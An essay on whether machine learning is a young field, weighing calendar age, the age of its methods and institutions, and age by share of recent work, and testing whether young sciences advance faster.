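# Is Machine Learning a Young Field, and Does Its Age Matter?

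## What is being claimed when machine learning is called young

Machine learning is the study and building of programs that improve at a task by fitting data instead of following hand-written rules. It is central to artificial intelligence (AI), the wider effort to make machines do what takes intelligence in people. Researchers often describe it as a young field. In *Machine learning* (2015), a review for the journal *Science*, Michael I. Jordan of the University of California, Berkeley, and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University wrote that despite its commercial successes, machine learning "remains a young field with many underexplored research opportunities".

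People who call machine learning young often draw a conclusion from its age. Some expect fast progress, some ask for patience with weak theory and loose methods, and some want extra care with products built on so new a science. Whether any of these conclusions follows is a separate question from whether the field is young.

### How machine learning works

Jordan and Mitchell define a learning problem by a task, a measure of performance and some training experience. In detecting credit-card fraud, the task is to label each transaction "fraud" or "not fraud", the measure might be the share of correct labels, and the experience is past transactions whose correct labels the bank already knows. A program has learned if it gets better at labelling as it works through those records. If the bank minds missed fraud more than false alarms, it can choose a measure that penalizes missed fraud more heavily,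 and training on the same records may then produce a different program.

This is supervised learning, in which every example comes with its right answer. In unsupervised learning the examples have no answers, and the program searches them for structure, such as clusters of similar items. In reinforcement learning the program acts and then receives a signal of how well it did, often only after a long series of moves.

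Deep learning, the dominant approach since about 2012, is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Each layer consists of simple units, and each unit turns the numbers it receives into a new number by a formula with adjustable parameters. Training repeats one cycle. The network produces an output, the training program measures the error, works out for every parameter which way to shift it so that the error shrinks, and shifts them all a little. In symbols:

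θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the error, ∇L for the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η for the step size. *Machine Learning* (2025), an overview chapter for particle physicists, credits deep learning with much of the field's growth over the past decade. It also traces physicists' use of machine learning back to the late 1980s, so the subject is hardly new to them.

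### What Jordan and Mitchell meant

The 2015 review uses the word "young" twice, for slightly different purposes. Jordan and Mitchell first use it to explain why the field is still expanding fast, often because some practical need leads a researcher to formulate a new kind of learning problem. Their example is the recommendation system, which uses records of who bought what to predict what else each person might want. They use the word again in the sentence about underexplored opportunities, which introduces a comparison between programs and people. Most programs of 2015 learned one function from one source of data, whereas people learn many skills over many years, roughly from simple to hard, as when they crawl before they walk, and often work on a problem in teams.

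Neither passage gives a founding date, and the field's calendar age depends heavily on which event one picks. In *Demystifying Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell* (Smith, 2026), Mitchell recalls doing machine learning research since he was a PhD student in the 1970s. He had therefore spent more than 35 years in the field when he and his coauthor called it young. They seem to have meant that much remained to be done, which is a reasonable use of the word but can be true of a field at any age.

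### Three inferences from youth

The argument that a field will advance quickly because it is young assumes that its unexplored problems are easy. The reasoning is that nobody has yet made the easy discoveries, so the coming years should bring many of them. But researchers may have left a problem unsolved either because they had no time for it or because they tried and got nowhere.

Some people use machine learning's youth as an excuse, arguing that critics should not hold it to the standards of physics, which has had centuries to build its theory. They assume that the field's weaknesses come from lack of time. If the weaknesses come from bad habits, or from rewards for the wrong kind of work, waiting will not fix them.

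The argument that machine learning's youth calls for caution is about its products. Wright (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the Computing Community Consortium about an essay by Jordan, argued that people still have much to learn about building machines that might make life-altering decisions. Wright wrote that humans must keep checking the machines' work because nobody can predict what serious engineering flaws will turn up. This argument assumes that gaps in the science lead to failures in the product, which is plausible in many cases but doesn't necessarily follow.

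A person can accept that machine learning is young and still reject every one of these. Suppose a statistician agrees that the field is young, and her hospital is thinking of buying a program to read X-rays. She can doubt that the field will advance quickly, because the remaining problems may be the hard ones. She can refuse to excuse a sloppy trial, because testing a program on patients it has never seen takes no advanced theory, and a field can do it in its first year. If this program has already read a hundred thousand X-rays in careful trials, she can decline to ask for special precautions, because she learns more about the program from those trials than from the field's age.

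### Earlier versions of the claim

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, made a related claim in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973). He had no doubt that machines would eventually match people at any intellectual task, though he admitted that the evidence for this had not changed appreciably in twenty years. He thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a programme likely to produce it by a given date. He considered the problem about as hard as designing an artificial animal out of DNA that would have chosen traits and breed true.

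McCarthy conceded that progress in the theory of AI had been "disappointingly slow", but said it was no worse than in other slow sciences, naming genetics before the DNA breakthrough, embryology, and the high-energy physics of his own day. This was partly a plea for patience, but he was comparing AI with slow sciences, not new ones (embryology was far older than AI). He blamed "wrong or inadequate methodological ideas", which he said had kept people who wanted to do theory away from the right problems. That cause has nothing to do with age, and if he was right about it, more years of the same work would have changed little. His remedy was to separate the epistemological problems (roughly, what a program must know about the world and in what form) from the heuristic ones (how it should search for an answer), and to concentrate on the epistemological ones first. He had been proposing this since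 1959 and regretted that he had not convinced many others.

In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks agreed that AI was at an early stage, but he saw this as a reason to doubt that progress would be fast. "We have hardly even gotten started on Artificial Intelligence," he wrote in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, though he estimated that researchers had put at least a million person-years into it since 1956. Many outsiders found the field shiny, exciting and new, but Brooks agreed only that it was exciting. Replying to a reader, he called AI "mostly in its research infancy" and compared it to chemistry, which went through centuries of confusion and wrong paths. He suggested that when Mendeleev drew up his first periodic table in 1869, people probably thought they were suddenly much closer to turning lead into gold.

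It is reasonable to infer that a problem is probably hard if a great deal of work has produced only a small part of what people wanted, but the forecast has held up less well. Brooks saw no "sudden inflection point" in 2018. Eight years later, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) treats it as given that neural networks perform a wide range of tasks at a superhuman level. Brooks had also conceded, in another reply, that he and his colleagues once dismissed backpropagation, the standard way of computing how to adjust a neural network's parameters, as a dead end. The long record of slow progress was weak evidence about what would happen once people changed their methods.

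The same premise appears in data science, the analysis of large bodies of data for insight, which overlaps heavily with machine learning. *A data science axiology* (2023) describes the subject as in its infancy and, within a few lines, refers to its "60-year development". It also contains two of the inferences: that data science may need only decades to mature where science took 400 years, and that practitioners should meanwhile stick to standard, demonstrable methods and avoid uses such as predicting failures in nuclear power plants. The paper recommends this care because the results are probabilistic, sometimes fragile and hard to explain, which it treats as features of data science itself. If they are, the same care will still be needed when the field is mature.

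Some deep learning theorists make the argument from youth. Simon and colleagues say that understanding of neural networks "remains primitive": engineers still train them with methods found mostly by trial and error, and theory plays little part in daily practice. They also date deep learning theory back to the middle of the last century, when the first mathematical models of the neuron appeared. They argue that it is reasonable to expect a theory now, even though competent people have looked for one for decades, because the practical success of deep learning is comparatively recent and has given theorists many new systems to study. They add that many more people from more disciplines are now working on the problem, and that major sciences have usually taken at least several decades to develop.

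The appeal to several decades is weak on its own, because the theory has already had several decades by their own dating. It works only if we count from the practical successes instead. There is a fair case for doing so, since some of the regularities that theorists now want to explain became known only when engineers built very large networks. But the argument then depends on the new evidence, and very little on the number of years.

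Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, agree that the field is far from a scientific theory of AI, but they blame developers' habits rather than the field's youth. When a trained model misbehaves, developers patch it and seldom ask why training produced the behaviour. For example, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men when a user asked for a "CEO". OpenAI responded by adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests without telling them, which made the pictures more varied but left the model's bias unchanged. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to study how behaviour develops during training. Their remedy has little in common with McCarthy's, but like him 53 years earlier, they trace the problem to how people work.

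### Maturity and age

Most of these writers care more about the field's maturity than its age. A field is mature when it has shared problems, dependable methods and results that later work can build on. Age doesn't guarantee any of these. Medicine was thousands of years old before it had germ theory, although Biderman and colleagues point out that doctors were already improving treatments without a causal account of disease. A new field also doesn't have to take long to mature. Simon and colleagues note that researchers can record every parameter and every error of a neural network during training, which makes experiments unusually easy to run and repeat, and that few fast-moving sciences offer anything similar.

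The distinction matters for all three inferences. The plea for patience depends on the field being recent, because the reason given is a lack of time. The argument for care with products depends only on the field being immature, and would apply equally to an immature science that was three centuries old. The forecast of fast progress strictly depends on discoveries being within reach, not on the field being recent or immature.

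Machine learning does well by the first mark of maturity. Researchers share datasets, which Mitchell considers one of the field's fortunate features because people with rival methods can run them on the same data and see which performs better. He told Smith that such results matter more than the reputations of senior researchers in the long run, although reputation strongly influences what people work on in the short run.

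Dependable methods are scarcer. *Position: Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (2024) calls the field a "maturing science" and recommends a four-phase standard from biostatistics, modelled on drug testing. First, a researcher proposes a method and supports it with reasons or proofs. The second phase tests it in a narrow setting, and the third in a wide range of settings. The fourth establishes when it beats the alternatives, when it does not, and what its pitfalls are. A method that gets the best score on one shared test has perhaps reached the second phase. The tests themselves are also in question. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the measurement of AI as "nascent", without the formal foundations that measurement has in physics and psychology.

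Biderman and colleagues begin their account of results that others can build on with the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's list of what makes a good theory: it predicts accurately, is consistent with itself and with neighbouring theories, reaches beyond the facts that prompted it, makes few assumptions, and leads to new discoveries. They find that most AI research cannot sensibly be judged by this list because it does not aim to produce theories of that kind. So they propose a more practical sequence of goals. Researchers should first be able to predict a property of a model before training ends, then to intervene when training is going wrong, and finally to design training that reliably produces the properties they want.

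The field's progress on that ladder is uneven. AI laboratories can already predict a network's final training error with reasonable accuracy from its size and the computing budget. Biderman and colleagues see good progress on memorisation, the tendency of models to store passages of their training data, and very little on fairness. They rate mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network, as promising but still mostly descriptive. When researchers find a mechanism in one network, they usually do not know whether a larger network has it, or even one of the same size trained from a different random start. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) says that people often call this research "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has not yet settled on a common framework.

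How much a field can do is also separate from how well it understands its problems. Michael Littman, who has worked on reinforcement learning since the late 1980s, began with a program for noughts and crosses on his home computer, and has seen the field go on to master Go and video games. He says in an interview, *From teaching machines to teaching people* (Scallan, 2026), that the questions that drew him in are still hard, including how a program can use the result at the end of a game to work out what it should have done at the beginning. Applying neural networks to such problems "doesn't make them better understood", in his view. "It just makes them more solved in a practical sense."

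## Four ways to measure the age of machine learning

In 2026 machine learning was nine years old, or seventy, or more than two hundred, depending on what one counts. Calendar age is the time since a chosen founding event. Age by work done is how long ago researchers did the field's typical piece of research, so a fast-growing field counts as young even if it was founded long ago. The third measure is the age of the methods that practitioners use now, and the fourth is the age of the field's institutions, meaning its journals, conferences and degrees. People who disagree about whether machine learning is young may be using different measures.

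### Calendar age

| Year | Event | Age in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1805 | Adrien-Marie Legendre publishes the method of least squares, for fitting a formula to data | 221 |
| 1943 | Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts publish a mathematical model of the neuron | 83 |
| 1955 | Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen describe machines that learn to recognize letters | 71 |
| 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop launches "artificial intelligence" as a field | 70 |
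| 1958 | Frank Rosenblatt presents the perceptron, an early neural network | 68 |
| 1959 | Arthur Samuel publishes his work on a program that learns checkers | 67 |
| 1986 | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publish their paper on backpropagation | 40 |
| 2012 | A deep network wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin | 14 |
| 2017 | Researchers at Google introduce the transformer | 9 |

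The case for 1805 is that fitting a line to data is already a simple form of learning from data. *From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026) includes linear and logistic regression in its count of machine learning publications, because many supervised methods grew out of them and researchers still use them as baselines. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has suggested that "applied statistics" would have been a better name for AI from the start. *Between the Booms*, a column on the history of AI in Communications of the ACM, counters that the approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics or probability. Statistics supplied much of the mathematics, but no continuous line of research connects Legendre to the present.

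Work (2016), in *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, dates the first recognizable AI research to 1943, when McCulloch and Pitts published their model of the neuron. They treated a neuron as a unit that fires when it receives enough input, and today's networks still consist of simple units joined together. But their model had no procedure for adjusting itself to examples, which makes it an awkward starting point for a field about learning.

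The Dartmouth workshop is a better starting point for AI than for machine learning. Brooks counted his million person-years of AI research from 1956, the year of the workshop. The workshop's proposal did list "neuron nets" among its interests, but in the following decades leading AI researchers turned to programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. In *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning*, Mendon-Plasek (2020) looks for the origins of machine learning in pattern recognition instead, a line of research with strong roots in electrical engineering. Selfridge and Dinneen wanted a machine that could tell a printed A from a printed O, having rejected straight lines as too simple and faces as too complicated. The machine had to find features that separated the labelled examples, then use them to classify new letters of any size, angle or font. This is very close to what people now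 call supervised learning.

The late 1950s are the natural starting point if the field's age is counted from a program that actually learned something. *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell* (Mitchell, 2026), a lecture covering a "seventy five year history", describes Samuel's checkers program as perhaps the first demonstration of a program learning to do something interesting. The program scored each board position by adding up features that Samuel had chosen, such as the number of pieces on each side, and learned how much weight to give each feature by playing against itself. After eight to ten hours, it could beat him. Rosenblatt's perceptron learned from labelled images. The machine he built had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, and training strengthened or weakened the weights to improve the fit.

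The perceptron had only one layer of adjustable weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such a network cannot represent even "exclusive or", the function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Adding layers would remove the limit, but researchers needed a way to adjust weights that affect the output only through other layers. In 1986 "Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors" made one such method, backpropagation, widely known. People who date the field from then can point out that engineers still use it.

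Some people date machine learning from 2012 or 2017 because of the successes that followed. The 2012 contest began deep learning's dominance, and the transformer, a neural network design introduced in 2017, led to the large language models behind today's chatbots. But the winning network of 2012 learned by backpropagation, which was already decades old, so its success can hardly be the beginning of the field. These dates make more sense as the start of an era, which may be all some people mean when they call the field young.

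No choice from this list is neutral, and the choice matters to forecasters who use a field's start date to estimate how much longer it will need. A field can also seem young because people have forgotten its history. According to Communications of the ACM, computer scientists regarded neural networks as old and discredited in the late 1970s and as new and exciting in the mid-1990s. In 1994, the head of the AI group at Manchester University listed them as the most recent of AI's few successes, about 35 years after the perceptron.

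### The age of the methods

A chatbot built in 2026 combines methods of different ages. It is typically a transformer, a nine-year-old design. Its developers train it with the form of backpropagation that became popular forty years ago. Mendon-Plasek traces the loss function, the formula for the error that training reduces, to pattern recognition researchers who borrowed it from statistical decision theory in the late 1950s. Game-playing programs also use older ideas. Samuel combined a learned scoring function with a search through possible moves, and Mitchell notes that the programs that beat the world champions at chess, backgammon and Go reused his ideas.

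The part that should set the date depends on the question. The newest essential part of a system is probably the best measure of how much experience engineers have with their tools. For language models, that part dates from 2017. Mathematicians have had much longer to study the training procedure, so a question about that calls for a much earlier date.

By this measure a field can also get younger. Ross Quinlan presented a program for learning decision trees in 1980, using an idea he had encountered as a student about fifteen years earlier. A decision tree classifies an example by applying a series of tests to its features. Mitchell says that by 2010 decision tree learning was probably one of the most widely used approaches in commercial machine learning, so a leading method of that year was at least thirty years old. Newer methods have since displaced many older ones. Méndez Isla and colleagues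 find two waves of this change in scientific research: deep learning spread from 2015 to 2021, and after 2022 researchers came to rely on commercial models whose data and training they could not inspect.

### The age of the institutions

Pattern recognition researchers were already asking in the 1960s what entitled them to their own conferences, jobs and funding. People who called their subject machine learning held their first workshop in 1980, at Carnegie Mellon. Tom Dietterich, who attended as a student, told Mitchell that there were probably thirty people in the room and thirty completely different talks. He also recalls that researchers there had no settled practice of testing a program on data it had not been trained on, which is now one of the field's most basic rules.

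Machine learning is about forty years old if dated from its main journal and conference. The journal *Machine Learning* began in 1986 and NeurIPS, now one of the field's largest conferences, in 1987. Machine learning degrees are perhaps half as old. Carnegie Mellon opened a machine learning department in 2006, but almost all of the twelve researchers Work interviewed in 2016 had doctorates in computer science with a focus on machine learning.

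Growth was uneven over those forty years. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s, according to Communications of the ACM. The borders with older fields are also unsettled. In 2026 NeurIPS featured 88 journal papers in a track meant to strengthen the link between machine learning and statistics. Of these, 64 came from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which started in 2022, and eight from the *Annals of Statistics*, which dates from 1973 (NeurIPS, 2026).

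### Age by work done

Suppose that a field's yearly output doubles every T years, so that its output at time s is proportional to 2^(s/T). Adding up everything from the distant past until now gives a total proportional to 2^(now/T). The total that existed t years ago was smaller by a factor of 2^(−t/T). The rest must date from the last t years:

share of all work done in the last t years = 1 − 2^(−t/T)

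If the doubling time is two years, researchers did 82% of all the field's work in the last five years. Setting the share to one half gives t = T, so half of all the work is younger than one doubling time. If we take the median piece of research as typical, the field's age by work done is T.

Doubling every two years is faster than most recent counts suggest. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, which is a doubling every 4.2 years. Méndez Isla and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that AI-related publications have grown by 23% a year since 2015, which gives a doubling time of 3.3 years. Growth came close to the two-year rate earlier, when NeurIPS attendance rose from 1,676 in 2012 to 8,008 in 2017 (NeurIPS, 2025). For comparison, *Below the Surface* (2026) cites a growth rate of about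 4.1% a year for science as a whole.

| What is growing | Period | Doubling time (years) | Share of work from the last five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network publications | 1980–1990 | 3.0 | 68% |
| NeurIPS attendance | 2012–2017 | 2.2 | 79% |
| AI-related publications | from 2015 | 3.3 | 64% |
| NeurIPS submissions | 2020–2025 | 4.2 | 56% |
| All scientific publications | long run | 17 | 18% |

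The neural-network figure comes from a tenfold rise that Work reports. The percentages are rough because each share assumes a constant growth rate, which machine learning has not had. Still, by the most recent of these counts, more than half of the field's work is under five years old. If submissions and attendance are at all comparable, the field has aged a little since 2017 because its growth has slowed.

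Conferences still receive many submissions. *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm* (root, 2025), a post on a peer-review forum, reports 19,797 submissions to the 2026 meeting of ICLR, another leading conference. Many of these papers may also be counted in the NeurIPS total, since authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the number of AI publications continued to grow in 2025.

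It is less clear what these publication counts measure. Méndez Isla and colleagues found 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025 by searching titles and abstracts for any of 255 techniques. Only about half are in computer science or engineering, and 15% are in medicine. A doctor who studies heart disease with logistic regression is using one of these techniques, but few people would call her work machine learning research. A stricter definition would lower the total and could change the doubling time.

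AI-written papers add another difficulty: if papers take much less effort to produce than before, their number may grow faster than the research behind them. In June 2026 NeurIPS (2026) announced that submissions to its position paper track must be substantially human-written, citing an acute risk to peer review.

### Why a growing field never gets older

The growth formula does not depend on when the field was founded. If a field's output doubles every four years, its typical piece of work is about four years old, whether the field has existed for a few decades or three centuries. Calling machine learning young in this sense means that it is growing fast. Other researchers have therefore had little time to check or build on most of the work, but this does not show that the field is at an early stage.

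Science as a whole is the best example. In the 1960s the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that scientific publications had been growing exponentially for at least a century, doubling every 10 to 15 years, as Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *The Scientization of Science 1900–2020*, recount. Price concluded in 1963 that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive at that moment. The formula shows where such a number comes from. If a scientist lives for 45 years after starting work and the number of scientists doubles every 15 years, the share is 1 − 2^(−3), or 87.5%. With a doubling time of 20 years it is 79%. (Only about 7% of all the human beings who have ever lived are alive now.)

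Modern science was about three centuries old when Price wrote, yet by this count almost all of it was recent. If growth had been as steady as he believed, someone could have said the same in 1863. But *Growth rates of modern science* (2014) could confirm an earlier estimate of exponential growth only for the last 70 years, not for the last 200. Even so, the measure cannot distinguish young sciences from old ones if nearly all of them are growing exponentially. *Big and Small* (2010) suggests that they are, because any field that stopped growing exponentially has died out, though this argument is a simplification.

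Age by work done starts to rise when growth slows. Machine learning's growth will have to slow eventually, since at the recent rate NeurIPS would receive about 1.3 million submissions in 2050. If the field's output had levelled off in 2025, after a long period of doubling every 4.2 years, its typical piece of work would be 13 years old by 2045. Nobody can say when growth will level off. Price predicted that the growth of science would do so, and Baker and colleagues call his prediction "ultimately incorrect".

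### The same arithmetic in the philosophy of science

The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach has used the growth formula to defend scientific realism, the view that our successful scientific theories are probably at least approximately true. Critics of realism point to the many theories that scientists once accepted because they worked well and later abandoned, such as the theory that heat is a fluid. They infer that scientists will probably abandon today's theories too. Philosophers call this argument the pessimistic induction.

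Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, replies that the critics' examples come from a tiny part of the history of science. He measures scientific work by the number of journal articles. Scientists published about 3 million articles from 1600 to 1915 and between 60 and 80 million from 1600 to 2010, so at least 95% of scientific work dates from after 1915. By a similar calculation, at least 80% dates from after 1950. The best-known list of abandoned theories, by the philosopher Larry Laudan, contains only theories that scientists gave up more than a century ago. Fahrbach wants to redraw the timeline of science so that each period's length is proportional to the work done in it. On that timeline, all of Laudan's examples fall in the first twentieth, while the best theories, such as evolution and the periodic table, have been stable for most of its length.

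*How the growth of science ends theory change* (Fahrbach, 2011) adds a calculation to show that the old rate of change cannot have continued. Physicists changed their theory of light at least four times between 1600 and 1915, or more than once for every million articles published in all of science. By the time Fahrbach wrote, scientists were publishing more than 6 million articles a year. At the old rate, a revolution should have occurred every other month.

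K. Brad Wray objects that earlier scientists could have made the same argument. With a doubling time of 20 years, a realist in 1900 could have calculated that scientists had done 87.5% of all their work since 1840, and could have dismissed the failures of earlier centuries as unrepresentative. Yet scientists later abandoned many of the best theories of 1900. In *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, Wray (2018) says that Fahrbach tacitly appeals to epistemic privilege by assuming, without showing, that today's scientists are better placed than their predecessors. Ruhmkorff, in *Resisting Scientific Realism*, a review of Wray's book of the same title, says that today's scientists are in the same position as earlier ones, who also knew that their theories were more accurate than those before.

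Wray is right that under steady exponential growth the share of recent work is the same in every generation, so it cannot distinguish ours from any other. In a later paper, *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, Fahrbach relies instead on the amount and quality of evidence, both of which do increase. For example, the best atomic clocks of the 1950s lost or gained a second in 300 years, while the best by 2010 would take about 3 billion years to do so. He argues that abandoned theories had passed only a moderate number of moderately hard tests, whereas today's best theories have passed a huge number, many of them severe.

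This is a better argument, but the growth of evidence is not enough to support it, because a scientist in 1900 also had far more evidence than one in 1800. Fahrbach also needs a reason to think that the current amount is sufficient. His reason is that he knows of no convincing case in recent decades of a highly successful theory being overturned. He leaves out fundamental physics, which he thinks needs separate treatment.

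Measuring machine learning by its total amount of work gives a very different impression from measuring it by the share that is recent. Méndez Isla and colleagues found 4.9 million publications, which on Fahrbach's figures is more than all the sciences together had produced by 1915. Their definition is very broad, however, and a paper is a crude unit (the sociologist Robert Merton preferred to compare sciences by hours of research). A large amount of work also doesn't guarantee strong theories. In psychology, Fahrbach's example, researchers have gathered masses of data but have spread them over so many small theories that none has gained much support.

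## Do sciences progress faster when they are young?

People who expect machine learning to advance quickly because it is young are applying a general belief about science, that fields move fastest near the beginning. The reasoning behind it has four steps:

1. Researchers make the easy discoveries first.
2. Later discoveries need more training and larger teams.
3. Each researcher therefore makes less progress as the field gets older.
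4. The field as a whole therefore slows down with age.

The evidence for the first three steps is fairly good, though much of it concerns inventions, crops and computer chips, which are not strictly sciences. The last step is weaker, because if each researcher achieves half as much, a field can still keep its pace by having twice as many researchers. Discoveries also seem to get harder because of the work people have already done, which accumulates faster in some fields than in others.

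### Easy discoveries first

The first step is most plausible where there is a fixed number of things to find. Anatomists began identifying the major organs of the human body in ancient times, and Ivar Sandström found the last one, the parathyroid gland, in 1880.

Arbesman (2009), in *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, looked for the same pattern in three fields where one can count discoveries and date them. He used size to measure how easy each discovery was. Large asteroids (minor planets) are easier to see than small ones, and he assumed that large mammals are easier to find too. For chemical elements he assumed the reverse, because heavy elements tend to be rare and unstable. He averaged the size of each year's discoveries and fitted an exponential curve:

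E(t) ∝ e^(−rt)

Here E is the ease of discovery in year t, and r is the rate at which it declines. Ease falls by half every ln 2 / r years.

| Discoveries | Period | Measure of ease | r per year | Ease halves every | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor planets | 1802–2008 | Mean diameter | 0.0250 | 28 years | 0.93 |
| Mammal species | 1760–2003 | Mean body weight | 0.0258 | 27 years | 0.31 |
| Chemical elements | 1669–2006 | Inverse of atomic weight | 0.00748 | 93 years | 0.35 |

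R² is the share of the variation that the curve explains, so only the asteroid result is strong. Size is a poor guide to how hard a mammal is to find. The okapi, a relative of the giraffe, weighs more than 200 kilograms, but zoologists described it only in 1901 because it lives deep in the forests of Central Africa. Arbesman also acknowledges that his curves may partly reflect the sizes of the things there were to find, since most mammals are small.

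None of the three fields slowed down in the way the argument predicts. Zoologists have described about 250 new mammal species per decade and chemists have added about four elements per decade, both at a fairly steady rate. The number of known asteroids grew roughly exponentially for most of the period, even as the new ones got smaller. Arbesman explains this by treating the number of discoveries as a product:

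discoveries per year = scientific output × ease of discovery

If output grows by 2.5% a year while the ease of discovery falls by 2.5% a year, the number of discoveries per year stays about the same. If output grows faster, that number rises.

These fields are also unusually simple because discovering something, such as an asteroid, doesn't add to the number left to find. In most sciences, a discovery can raise new questions, some of them easy to answer.

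### More to learn before starting

Discovery could get harder even if good ideas were as plentiful as ever. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, points out that people must first learn what is already known, which takes longer as knowledge accumulates. They can study for longer, or learn a narrower subject and work with others who know the rest. The microprocessor is one of his examples. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but of the three people involved, only Federico Faggin really knew how to turn the architecture into a working chip.

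To test this, Jones studied 2.1 million U.S. patents issued between 1975 and 1999, and found the ages of about 55,000 inventors by matching their names and zip codes to a public website of birthdays. The average team grew from 1.73 inventors to 2.33, and teams grew in all 36 technology categories. The age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields from one patent to the next, which he interprets as a 6% increase in specialization per decade.

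Other things also changed over those 25 years. For example, communication got cheaper, which makes large teams easier to run. Comparing different fields over the same period is therefore a better test. Jones measured the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on back. In fields where this tree of citations was larger, teams were larger and inventors switched fields less. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average, while patents for amusement devices had 1.41.

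However, the age at first patent hardly varied. In 31 of the 36 categories it was about 29, and it was at most weakly related to depth. Jones explains this by how people choose careers. If one field demanded several extra years of study for the same expected income, people would avoid it, so the length of training evens out across fields. People who enter a deep field instead learn a smaller part of it.

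The second step of the argument is therefore half right as a comparison between fields. People in deep fields do need larger teams, but they do not train for longer. A newcomer to a shallow field starts at about the same age as everyone else and covers more of the field. Depth also differs from age. The citation tree measures how much earlier work an invention builds on, and a busy field can accumulate that much work in a few years. The results are limited because patents record inventions, not scientific discoveries, and the inventors whose ages Jones could find were not a random sample.

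### Progress per researcher

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested the third step directly. They define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average income of college-educated men. Less talented researchers usually earn less, so they count for less in this measure.

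Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That growth rate, about 35% a year, was steady from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers rose by a factor of 18. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell to about one eighteenth of its 1971 level, an average decline of 6.8% a year.

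The exact factor depends on whose spending one counts. The narrowest count across the industry gives a factor of 8, and Intel's spending alone gives 347. Bloom and colleagues warn that the decline would look too steep if they had missed research in the early years, so they included firms that few people now remember. (Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.)

They found that research productivity fell in nearly every other area they studied, including by about 5% a year for crop yields and about 10% a year for the average firm in their sample. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

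The third step holds up well in these cases, but Moore's law is also a counterexample to the fourth. Chips improved at about the same rate in 2014 as in 1971, because firms hired enough researchers to offset the fall in each researcher's productivity.

Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while the research workforce grew by a factor of 18, so each doubling took roughly 14% more researchers than the one before. If firms had kept their 1971 workforce and each doubling had still been 14% harder than the last, the first would have taken two years and the tenth almost seven. By this estimate, the industry would have managed about ten doublings by 2014, making chips about a thousand times denser than in 1971 instead of three million times.

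So a field slows down overall when its research effort grows more slowly than its research productivity falls. This gives a better reason than the original one to expect young fields to be fast. They are often small, and it is much easier to multiply a hundred researchers by 18 than to multiply a million. But in that case a field's speed comes from recruitment, and it will slow when recruitment slows, whatever its age. Machine learning has also multiplied its researchers, so its speed alone doesn't show that its research productivity is high.

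Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper, objects to how Bloom and colleagues measure progress. It argues that constant exponential growth is odd to expect, since each doubling adds as many transistors as all the previous ones combined. By 2014, a doubling added about three million times as many transistors as the first doubling after 1971. Counted in transistors, progress per researcher rose more than a hundred-thousandfold.

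Bloom and colleagues partly accept the point. They call their definition of an idea convenient, and say that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Percentages make sense for economists, who want to explain steady percentage growth in incomes. It is less clear that a science must produce more every year to avoid being called slow. Zoologists who describe 250 new mammals every decade are keeping a steady pace if we count new species, but slowing down if we measure percentage growth in the number of known species.

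The paper also contains a reason to doubt that age causes the decline. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity in semiconductors may have fallen so fast because research effort rose so sharply. Ideas get harder to find as research progresses, and the industry did an enormous amount of research. If firms had spread the same work over a century, productivity would presumably have fallen about as far, only more slowly.

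### Large fields

A field that recruits more researchers to make up for falling productivity also grows, which may create other problems. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They expected the turnover of ideas to slow when a field publishes very many papers, for two reasons. First, readers with too much to read fall back on famous papers and judge new work by its relation to them. Second, when many new ideas appear at once, readers divide their attention among them, so no idea may get enough attention to spread through the whole field.

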